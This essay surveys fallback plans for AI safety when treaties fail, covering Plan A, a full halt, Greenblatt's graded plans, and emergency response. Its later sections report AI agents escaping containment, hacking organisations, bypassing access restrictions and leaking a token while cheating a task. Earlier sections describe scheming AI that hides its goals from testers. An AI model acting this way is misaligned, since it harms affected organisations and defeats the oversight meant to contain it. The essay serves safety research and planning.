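# Planning AI alignment work for worlds where the preferred strategy fails

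## What a theory of victory is, and what it means to plan for its failure

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Most people in the field have some account of how the arrival of very powerful AI could go well. In one account, the United States and China agree to slow down together. In another, a careful company stays ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to work on safety. These accounts can fail, and people who rely on one have to decide how much of their effort to devote to futures where it fails.

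The underlying technical problem is alignment, which means building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described it as making "a mind that's smarter than you, that shares your values". He stressed that failures can stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong goals may understand its position and conceal those goals until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot count on testing to reveal the fault. The worst result is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future.

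AI governance is the work of shaping how people build and use AI, through law, treaties, institutions and company policy. LawAI's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes a community that analyses the problems, identifies the options and proposes policies.

Two quantities determine how much room that work has. The first is timelines, a probability distribution over when AI becomes transformative. *Components of strategic clarity* counts AI as transformative if its effects on society's long-term course are extreme and practically irreversible, on the scale of the industrial revolution or worse. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, of 59 people at a summit in February 2026, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033. Commenters objected that people who expect AI soon are more likely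 to attend such a summit, which probably makes the median date earlier. Kokotajlo's median for a narrower milestone, fully automated AI research, is the end of 2028.

The other quantity is lead time, meaning how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals. A company with an eight-month lead can slow down for at most eight months to do extra safety work before a rival overtakes it.

### Endgame and strategy

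A theory of victory combines an endgame, meaning a desired end state, with a strategy for reaching it. This definition comes from *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (Katzke and Bullock, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis. The term originated in warfare, and some people in AI governance were already using it before the paper defined it.

Katzke and Bullock ask for an endgame of existential security, in which the existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. They set this demanding standard because small yearly risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, the expected time to catastrophe is 100 years, and humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99 to the power of 100). If the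 yearly risk is 0.1%, the expected time is 1,000 years and the chance of surviving a century is about 90%. Katzke and Bullock want an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. They think nuclear deterrence falls short because it holds only as long as the leaders of nuclear states behave rationally. They also want an endgame to leave humanity's options open, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship.

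The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop at once, voluntarily. It also has to be prescriptive, meaning that it gives people something to do, so hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt progress doesn't qualify.

Katzke and Bullock give two reasons to start from a theory of victory rather than list the dangers and work against each. One is an analogy with a chess beginner who learns one sound opening instead of memorising every trap, though this is only suggestive. The stronger reason is that people who work against separate dangers can undo one another's efforts without noticing, because a measure against one threat may make another worse.

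They offer three candidates and do not choose between them:

- An AI moratorium, in which states coordinate to prevent development beyond a set threshold indefinitely.
- An "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, with the power to enforce security on everyone else.
- Defensive acceleration, in which governments and developers favour protective technologies so that defence keeps outpacing attack.

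Each has an obvious way to fail. States may refuse to coordinate, the Leviathan's builders may make a mistake that nobody can later correct, and companies in pursuit of profit may not favour defence. Katzke and Bullock therefore add the criterion of robustness, which requires a theory to hold up across all plausible scenarios. They expect a robust theory to be a set of conditionals, with a different pair of endgame and strategy for each scenario. Read strictly, this means a robust theory already includes its fallback. In practice people work mostly on a single pair, and "theory of victory" here means one such pair.

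An unusually detailed example is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay the creation of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two states would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side may inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would capture about 98.5% of existing chips. In the mid-2030s both countries would pause at AI on the level of top human experts and use those systems, under guard, to work on alignment.

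### The same fears, different strategies

People who fear the same outcomes can still favour different plans. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine strategic visions for avoiding three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the use of AI by a small group to concentrate power. BlueDot's course page *Visions of Victory* maps the visions along two axes, private versus government control and centralised versus distributed development. The report rates each vision on the three dangers and on feasibility, and describes these ratings as subjective.

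The visions differ on concrete policy. A larger American lead over China looks valuable in some of them but less so in those that try to preserve an international balance of power. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all. Delaney and colleagues find that the differences depend on empirical questions, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will disrupt relations between states. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* reaches a similar conclusion after comparing three broad strategies. Cooperative development does best if timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. A race for strategic advantage becomes more viable if timelines are short or alignment is moderately hard, particularly where cooperation looks unlikely. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short, but it is also the least viable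 of the three.

Even one of Plan A's contributors preferred other strategies. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, they called it the best plan anybody has written up in such detail, but not the best they had seen. They preferred either a much longer halt of more than 25 years or a version that restricts the supply of computing power and lets research on algorithms continue. LawAI's essay on what it calls "radical optionality" argues that governments should avoid betting on one path and quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers to respond to many. That is also a strategy, and it can fail if governments have not built those things by the time they need them.

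### What counts as a fallback world

The preferred strategy is the theory of victory that a community mainly works towards. A fallback world is a possible future in which the preferred strategy has failed but people can still change the outcome. The same future can be a fallback world for one strategy and not for another. If treaty talks collapse and American companies race ahead, the people who worked for the treaty are in a fallback world, but those who wanted an American lead are not, because their plan is on track.

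The second half of the definition separates a fallback world from one already lost. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the state of AI safety, describes a lost world as one past the point of no return, where doom is both likely and effectively outside the safety community's control. (Its author thinks this point has not come.) The lack of control is what matters for planning, so a world with a 90% chance of takeover is still a fallback world if good work could reduce that to 80%.

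It is harder to tell delay from failure. The most useful attempt, for the case of a treaty, is *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It lists fifteen developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Barnett considers four of them reversible, including a refusal by states to accept inspections and a lack of credible enforcement. A treaty that stalls for one of those reasons is delayed but has not failed. He considers five others almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, since no developer can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. After that, limits on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to police the running of models, which is harder because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train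 may run on a handful.

A delay can also become a failure without any single event marking the change. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After a two-year delay, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 at the low rate and about 28 at the high rate, assuming the same training time. Inspectors might find a cluster of 11,000 chips but would have little hope of finding one of 28. Nobody knows which rate will hold, and Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return, so people may be well into a fallback world before they can tell.

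Finally, a plan's own safeguards are not fallbacks. Plan A has a reversibility clause, which requires that the data centres built under the deal be destroyed if the deal breaks down, so that a renewed race would not start with ten or a hundred times the computing power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the aim is to return to roughly the situation before the deal. The clause is part of the preferred strategy and has to be negotiated with the rest of it. Fallback planning starts with the separate question of what safety researchers should do once the race has resumed.

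### Three ways to end up in one

Three fallback worlds recur in arguments about how to divide effort. In the first, governance has failed and developers are racing. No binding agreement limits development, and each developer has little lead time to give up. *Have we already lost?* says that voluntary commitments by individual companies, which the 2024 plan relied on, are unlikely to hold. Such worlds differ in how much effort goes into reducing the risk, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has graded plans by that level of effort, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*.

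In the second, powerful AI arrives before the preparations are done, which can happen even if governments are willing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology to verify what goes on inside data centres would take one to two years to prepare. A two-year effort that began in December 2026 would finish at Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research, so on his forecast there is about an even chance that it would be too late.

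In the third, unaligned systems are already in use, inside companies and governments or on hardware that nobody supervises. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends acting as if loss of control could happen but has not happened yet, with emergency response plans, close monitoring and limits on where people deploy such systems. That advice applies to the period just before this world begins. Once the systems are in use, this remains a fallback world as long as people can contain them or limit the damage.

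These worlds overlap, and one can cause another. In Barnett's table of dependencies, states' refusal to accept verification can directly cause the development of catastrophically dangerous models, and that can lead to the release of these models, including ones that can run without human help. The probabilities of these worlds can therefore add up to more than 100%. A planner might give the race a probability of 50%, early arrival 40% and unaligned systems in use 30%, for a total of 120%. It would be a mistake to treat the worlds as mutually exclusive and divide staff among them in proportion to these probabilities.

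### A hundred researchers and a one-in-five treaty

Public bodies also have to divide their effort this way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission's AI Office and the national safety institutes have limited resources for several kinds of risk. They may neglect nearer, more measurable harms if they overestimate loss of control, and their safeguards may lag behind the technology if they underestimate it. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that attendees' memos at the February 2026 summit reflected broad agreement that readiness for several futures matters more than predicting which one arrives, but that agreement is too general to determine how many people to reassign.

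Suppose 100 researchers want to prevent AI takeover, and 80 of them work towards a treaty between the United States and China, on verification hardware, policy and diplomacy. They give the treaty a one in five chance. This is the top of the 5–20% range that Plan A gives for its plan or something like it, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the deal happens. Using both figures, 17 futures in 100 have a treaty and no catastrophe, 3 have both, and 80 have no treaty.

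Only some of those 80 are fallback worlds. Suppose, for illustration, that the treaty is merely late in 10 of them, no one can change the outcome in 15, and alignment proves easy enough in another 15 that things go well without further help. That leaves 40 fallback worlds, twice as many as the futures where the treaty arrives on time, and only twenty researchers who are not already working on the treaty.

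Some of the eighty may already be doing useful work for those 40 worlds. Katzke and Bullock suggest that, where no theory of victory is clearly best, people should prefer measures that serve several. Chip monitoring or better security at AI companies, for example, could matter with or without a treaty. Katzke and Bullock add that if few such measures exist, it may be better to commit fully to one theory or a small group of compatible ones. The other twenty could write response plans for AI systems that have escaped supervision, or develop safety methods that a company with a three-month lead would have time to use. They could also join the eighty, since twenty more people might raise the odds from one in five to one in four.

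## Failed governance and a race: plans for each level of political will

When negotiations fail, the time left for safety research depends on political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to reduce AI risk. Researchers may have a year or more, or almost no time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a plan for each level of political will and adds a Plan E for a world with hardly any.

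| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Focused safety work during the lead that the government secures |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Alignment work, then a fast and possibly makeshift handoff to AI systems |
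| D | A small team inside a company, with little backing | A limited amount of computing power | Getting safety research out of the AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Raising political will |

In a handoff, AI systems take over nearly all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks, and make the strategic decisions.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He nevertheless concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Plan A's low risk helps little if the political will for it never appears, so he has to weigh both how likely each level of will is and how far extra work would reduce the risk at that level.

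Plan C can't be a shortened Plan A, because Plan A has ten years and Plan C has a lead of only two to nine months. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment and that the work will probably take more than a year. He doubts that human researchers could do it on their own even in a decade. He thinks success is plausible if, within that decade, developers build trustworthy AI researchers at about human level and run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed. A company with a few months has to aim lower, for AI systems it can trust to continue the alignment work while alignment remains unsolved for much smarter systems.

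Under Plan D, the safety team can choose only how to use the computing power it gets, not when the company slows down. Under Plan E, there is hardly any such team to support, so Greenblatt's advice is political.

These percentages are one researcher's judgement. Kokotajlo's estimates follow the same pattern. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under a deal at roughly 15%. But the two men work closely together, so their agreement adds little independent support.

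### The five options in AI 2040

Greenblatt later became a co-author of *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the winner has to choose a policy. Kokotajlo described five options to 80,000 Hours:

- Plan D, for "do nothing" or "default". Companies race as fast as they can through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The government helps them in order to beat China.
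- Plan C, "burn the lead". The United States still races, but regulates its companies as far as it can without losing. That allows a delay of a few months at most.
- Plan B. The United States spends its lead in the same way and also tries to degrade China's AI capabilities.
- Plan A. The two countries make a verified deal to slow down.
- Plan S, for "shut it all down".

Some of these letters have changed meaning since 2025. Greenblatt's Plan D describes what a small safety team should do in a company that barely supports it, whereas Plan D in *AI 2040* is the race. His Plan B requires the US government to gain one to three years by any means, but Plan B in *AI 2040* specifies the means, a conflict with China. An adviser who recommends "working on Plan D" could therefore mean helping a poorly supported safety team or joining the race.

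Kokotajlo said that a government could choose plan B, C or D at the outset, or fall back on it after failed negotiations. In the project's short scenarios for these plans, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. The project could have chosen other reasons, but this one gives people working on a treaty something specific to watch for. If Washington rules out inspections of its own data centres, they should expect to need one of the lower plans.

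### What Plan A asks for, and why it takes ten years

The core of Plan A is a ban on fast, automated intelligence explosions. It also requires companies to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo expects slower progress and open research to let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single project gains overwhelming power. The last component, described in the previous section, is the promise to destroy new data centres if the deal collapses.

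Each country would regulate its own companies, and the two would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If researchers hadn't solved alignment by the planned date, the pause could continue indefinitely.

The plan aims for a delay of about a decade because a longer one would be risky, according to Astral Codex Ten. Arms control agreements decay. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government might also hide the 1.5% of chips that inspectors are likely to miss, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using them would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Training also gets cheaper over time, which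 makes hidden projects harder to find. A world without advanced AI also remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might prevent.

These reasons are in tension with the option of an indefinite pause. If alignment takes thirty years, the deal still faces decay, hidden projects and cheaper training, and Plan A starts to resemble the long halt that its designers consider unstable.

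Plan A is a recommendation, so its scenario assumes that America makes good choices, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the text. Other countries behave realistically and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. Because America's good choices are assumed, the story's happy ending provides no evidence that the plan would succeed. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the scenario, finds it hard to tell which events people should aim for and which were included for realism, as thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

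Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, as thezvi also reports. One of his reasons is that strong transparency and verification would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. He can therefore support Plan A while advising people to put most effort into C and D, because some work on a treaty would still be useful without the full treaty.

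Other critics doubt that the two governments could run such a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to the AI Futures Project, points out that the plan has no procedure for reaching joint decisions beyond bargaining and threats between the two leaders. Countries may refuse to sign if a failed negotiation could lead to the destruction of a growing part of their economy. The lack of a procedure is a serious gap because Plan A requires the two governments to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling.

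Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, another critic argued that a deal might make the average Chinese citizen much richer but reduce the power of the few leaders who decide whether to sign. Someone replied that these leaders are losing the race and that an American superintelligence would be a much greater danger to them. That gives them a reason to sign only if they believe superintelligence is near, and the person who replied conceded that neither government takes AI that seriously yet.

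According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. If that is right, some of Plan A's extra time is available without a treaty. The early measures he recommends include chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research (perhaps 20%, with the rest for serving customers).

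### Would a full halt be easier?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the detailed proposals for Plan S. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed without the risk of extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious actors.

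Some supporters of a halt argue that it would be easier to achieve than Plan A because the rule is simple: nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep judging which new systems are safe while the industry keeps its momentum. Nobody yet knows how to write rules that reliably separate a good safety case (a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to build or use) from a bad one. Supporters also point out that societies have largely held back human cloning and, to a lesser extent, nuclear power.

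The precedents are weaker than they look. No government expected human cloning to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, and many countries kept building nuclear plants. The argument about regulators is stronger. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion illustrated it with a hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its model more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the model has also become more capable. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it opens talks, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that AI systems trained this way may be more inclined to deceive people. The president must then decide whether to threaten other countries over a change in a technical score.

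The commenter concluded that regulation of this kind couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and that governments are much better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories. The factor of two is a guess, but the story shows a step where Plan A could fail without any country openly breaking the deal.

Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that he thinks a halt would eventually collapse and AI progress would then resume at full speed. He also worries that a covert project would eventually overtake everyone during a complete halt, whereas under Plan A the open projects can move fast enough to stay ahead of it. Plan A also offers people something in return for their restraint. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and citizens receive a share.

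He doesn't hold this position firmly, and told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable. He added that a halt might be even better at preventing a concentration of power. He doubts that anyone can judge the politics in advance. He said people in Washington know what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after a few more years of AI progress. The AI Futures Project likewise called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

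The two plans would also leave different conditions behind if they collapsed, and people who plan for failure should care about this as much as about the odds of success. Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres. The researcher Tom Davidson argues that if the race then resumed and nobody had destroyed the new hardware, it would be faster and more dangerous. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, capacity grows tenfold in about two years and a hundredfold in about four, so even a short-lived deal could be followed by a much faster race.

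One variant of Plan S avoids this. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed that both sides destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines needed to build such factories. The commenter estimated that if the deal then collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild its chip industry and train the most advanced AI again. Governments could use those years to revive the deal.

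The project answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it makes covert projects more dangerous. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A's world, where computing power is abundant, but without a chip industry it could give its owner a decisive advantage after another decade of better algorithms. The commenter replied that chips tend to break after about five years, that espionage would probably expose the project, and that a hidden AI would have few robots or factories to take over. The project has a model of such cases and doesn't think the answer is obvious.

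Plan S also gives up computing power that safety researchers could use. Kokotajlo gave the example of an alignment method that works well but needs ten times as much computing power. A year or two of growth in capacity could meet that need, but without the growth, the method would slow developers' work tenfold.

The choice between these plans depends mostly on how long a deal would last. If it would break down within ten years, Plan A's attempt to use the time quickly makes sense, provided that the data centres are actually destroyed. If it could last for fifty years, a halt gives researchers more time and requires less of regulators. A version that dismantles the chip industry depends less on how long the deal lasts, since even a failed deal would add years of delay, but it requires the greatest sacrifice at the start. Its proposer argued that it is not as much harder politically than Plan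 A as it seems, because Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown, and the stock market might fall 30–50% as far as it would under full dismantling. Another commenter thought this overstated the effect of Plan A, because investors would expect growth to resume.

Plan S is a poor fallback for Plan A if the talks fail over inspections. Both plans need the United States and China to accept verification, and a country that refuses to let inspectors check a slowdown is unlikely to let them check a halt. Plan S could be a better fallback if countries sign a deal and the safety work then goes badly. According to thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to converge on wrong answers. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Inspectors and governments would need to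 agree beforehand on what counts as evidence that the safety work is failing, since companies and officials would by then have years of work invested in continuing.

### Spending a lead of a few months

The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* assumes much worse conditions than the main story does. The AI Futures Project confirmed in the discussion that it wrote the roadmap for Plan C, which has much less lead time than Plan A. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another co-author, assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. They also assume that its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, including a delay of several months, but remain biased towards carrying on. The roadmap's advice also applies if the US government is worried enough to regulate its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China.

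The first phase, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI systems make the work of AI researchers about three times as fast. Greenblatt and Larsen consider systems before that point too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research. The company uses this time to build the tests and tools it will need later.

In the second phase, mitigation, the systems become both dangerous and very useful. The danger is scheming, in which an AI hides its own goals and deliberately works against the people who test it. The company tries to limit the harm a schemer could do while getting as much safety work as possible from its AI systems. It also uses them to gain time, perhaps by developing better technology for verifying an international agreement or producing demonstrations of risk that persuade governments to act. If this succeeds, Plan A or B becomes feasible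 again.

The third phase is the pause, in which the company stops raising general capabilities and uses most of its lead to work on safety. By default, the pause begins when AI systems are capable enough that a handoff would be possible if they were trustworthy. They must at least be able to automate both AI research and technical safety work.

A company could pause earlier, when its systems are less dangerous, but it would then have weaker AI systems to help with safety research. Suppose it has a six-month lead and keeps two months in reserve, leaving four for the pause. If its AI systems triple the speed of safety research, the pause produces 12 months' worth of work at the old pace. If the company waits until they make research ten times as fast, the same pause produces 40 months' worth. Waiting also lets researchers study the more capable systems that people need to understand.

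These multipliers are invented for illustration, and they overstate the benefit of pausing later. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck as systems grow smarter, since people have to check the research before they can rely on it. Kokotajlo also expects that developers will have to halt and redo some training runs, which takes time however quickly an AI can think. The strategy also assumes that the company can reach the pause without losing control. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control to have more time for a safe handoff.

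They would change the timing in other circumstances. A company with an unusually long lead could pause earlier and still have enough time left at the later threshold. Poor security can also favour an early slowdown. If China's progress depends mostly on leaked American models and methods, American companies could move at the pace China would reach by default and lose little of their lead. Kokotajlo favours American regulation first for the same reason. In a Plan D world, where the company keeps training stronger systems regardless, the safety team may have to do its most important work at a higher level of capability than it would choose.

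The fourth phase begins with the handoff. The company should keep some of its lead for this phase, because the AI systems will also need time to build their successors safely. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend handing off deliberately once the systems look trustworthy enough, because the systems should then manage the situation better and faster than people can. But they think companies will probably raise capabilities too quickly and delay the handoff to keep people involved, until people can no longer follow events and control has passed to the AI systems without anyone deciding to hand it over.

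A successful handoff doesn't settle the outcome, because the leading company still has rivals. If aligned AI costs little more to build than unaligned AI, the leader can share its methods and competitors have a reason to adopt them. If it costs much more, competitors under pressure won't use it, and the leader's systems must either stay ahead despite the extra cost or persuade governments to require the safer methods. Reducing the cost of alignment methods may therefore matter as much as developing them.

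The roadmap also considers what the company could do if a handoff looked too dangerous. It could stop raising capabilities and let rivals overtake it, then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever leads. That would show governments that its warnings were sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives are very unlikely to accept this, and they worry that competitors would fail to use the results. Another option is to run detailed simulations of human brains, so that people could think at the speed of machines. They very tentatively estimate that this would take three to five years of massive AI-assisted effort, which makes it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

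Greenblatt and Larsen say that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, which could still mean a probability below 50% if there are several possible outcomes. They also expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the roadmap recommends. The plan has value if it makes takeover less likely than that behaviour would. A company can only follow it if its leaders have accepted the main decisions before the lead starts to shrink, because a safety team can't negotiate a four-month pause from scratch when the company is six months ahead.

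### Sorting futures by what states do

In 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher divided the possible futures differently, by how states respond to advanced AI. In the scenario they favour, countries build the means to restrict dangerous AI and then agree on a halt. In another, the US government runs a national project to develop advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In the third, governments intervene little, much as they do now. In the fourth, states keep AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. For each scenario, Barnett and Scher ask what would make it viable, what could go wrong, how a country could move from it to a better strategy, and what success would look like in the end.

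This sorting leaves out most of what matters to a safety researcher inside a company. The light-touch scenario can include Greenblatt's Plans C, D and E. In one of these worlds, the leading company stops for nine months to work on alignment. In another, it has almost nobody working on the problem, and Greenblatt estimates a 75% risk of takeover. The researcher's daily work would be very different in these two worlds, though relations between states might be the same.

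Greenblatt's sorting has the opposite weakness, because it treats the will to reduce risk and the time available as if they rose together. States that threaten each other's AI projects might delay powerful AI for years even if their leaders never think about misalignment. A government could also put enormous political will behind a national project and direct all of it toward speed. The project would count as Plan B if the government used its lead for safety, and could be closer to Plan D if it did not. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that *AI 2040* leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, although the United States has strong political motives for one and legal powers it could use.

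The 2025 plans also measure only the risk of AI takeover. Kokotajlo lists five major problems with superintelligence, including world war and concentration of power. A government that gains two years by fighting China's AI programme may look successful on Greenblatt's scale while making war more likely. Anyone choosing a fallback should therefore use Barnett and Scher's sorting to see which governments could still change course, and Greenblatt's to see how much time and support safety researchers have.

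Political will can change during a race. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before the automation of AI research. They usually ended with AI systems that could easily take over if they were misaligned, because people competing with one another had put them in charge of more and more. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in many games national leaders let the race become extreme, then reversed course and cooperated to shut AI down, usually too late. The reversal often followed an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre.

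The exercises are weak evidence of how often each outcome would occur, because the project wrote the starting conditions, used some of the games to develop its own forecast, and let the person playing the AI decide whether it was aligned. But the exercises do show how political will could jump from Plan D to Plan A within months. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing verification technology would take one to two years, so governments that changed their minds this quickly could enforce a deal in time only if somebody had done that work before a deal looked achievable.

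## Unaligned systems already in use: response, recovery and limiting the damage

If the race continues, companies will probably start using AI systems before they can show that the systems are aligned, and may limit them to their own research or sell them to the public. People who tried to prevent this can still catch and stop systems that act against their instructions, and prepare society to absorb the damage and recover. They can also try to make the outcome less terrible if humans permanently lose control.

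Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, points out that very little research covers what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. The framework uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which includes cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Preparation can reduce the cost where recovery is possible, but otherwise only work done beforehand to make the outcome less bad still matters.

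### How close this world was in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were already running systems that broke their rules. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes several other cases. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

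In September, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

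In the cases with a known motive, the agents were pursuing tasks people had given them. One agent published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. This is misalignment, because the developers wanted the agents to respect limits and the agents didn't, but it is far from scheming.

The strongest unreleased models may be worse than those already released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees at the two companies no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also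 debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the staff. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic's reply supports the report's central concern. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

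The public can't misuse an internal model, but the model can still act through the company's computers. OpenAI had never released the model that attacked Hugging Face. So this fallback world can begin before any public launch. The companies have already entered its early stages, in which they use systems that they can't fully trust but can still shut down.

### Detecting and stopping an incident

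The most systematic treatment of emergency response is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND. It covers cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. It divides the response into detection, escalation (deciding how serious an incident is and who must act) and containment.

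| Step | Gaps in 2025 | Who should do what |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on the best warning signs; little outside checking of developers' tests; models may behave differently when tested | Governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria. Developers and researchers standardise tests. Governments track computing power and share information. |
| Escalation | No clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency | Developers write protocols and rehearse them. Governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. |
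| Containment | Ordinary cybersecurity may be insufficient, especially if an AI gains resources before anyone detects it | Developers prepare fast, flexible measures and study new ones. Governments help protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. |

Openly published models are especially difficult to deal with. Anyone can modify and run them with little oversight, so there may be no operator to raise an alarm and no single place to switch them off.

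OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how these steps can fail separately. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company announced rules for responding to worrying activity (Fortune, 2026). Automated monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting it. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

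On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Detection was twice as fast as the August rule required. Under that rule, the run would have paused about 45 minutes after the incident began, but it took nearly three hours to stop.

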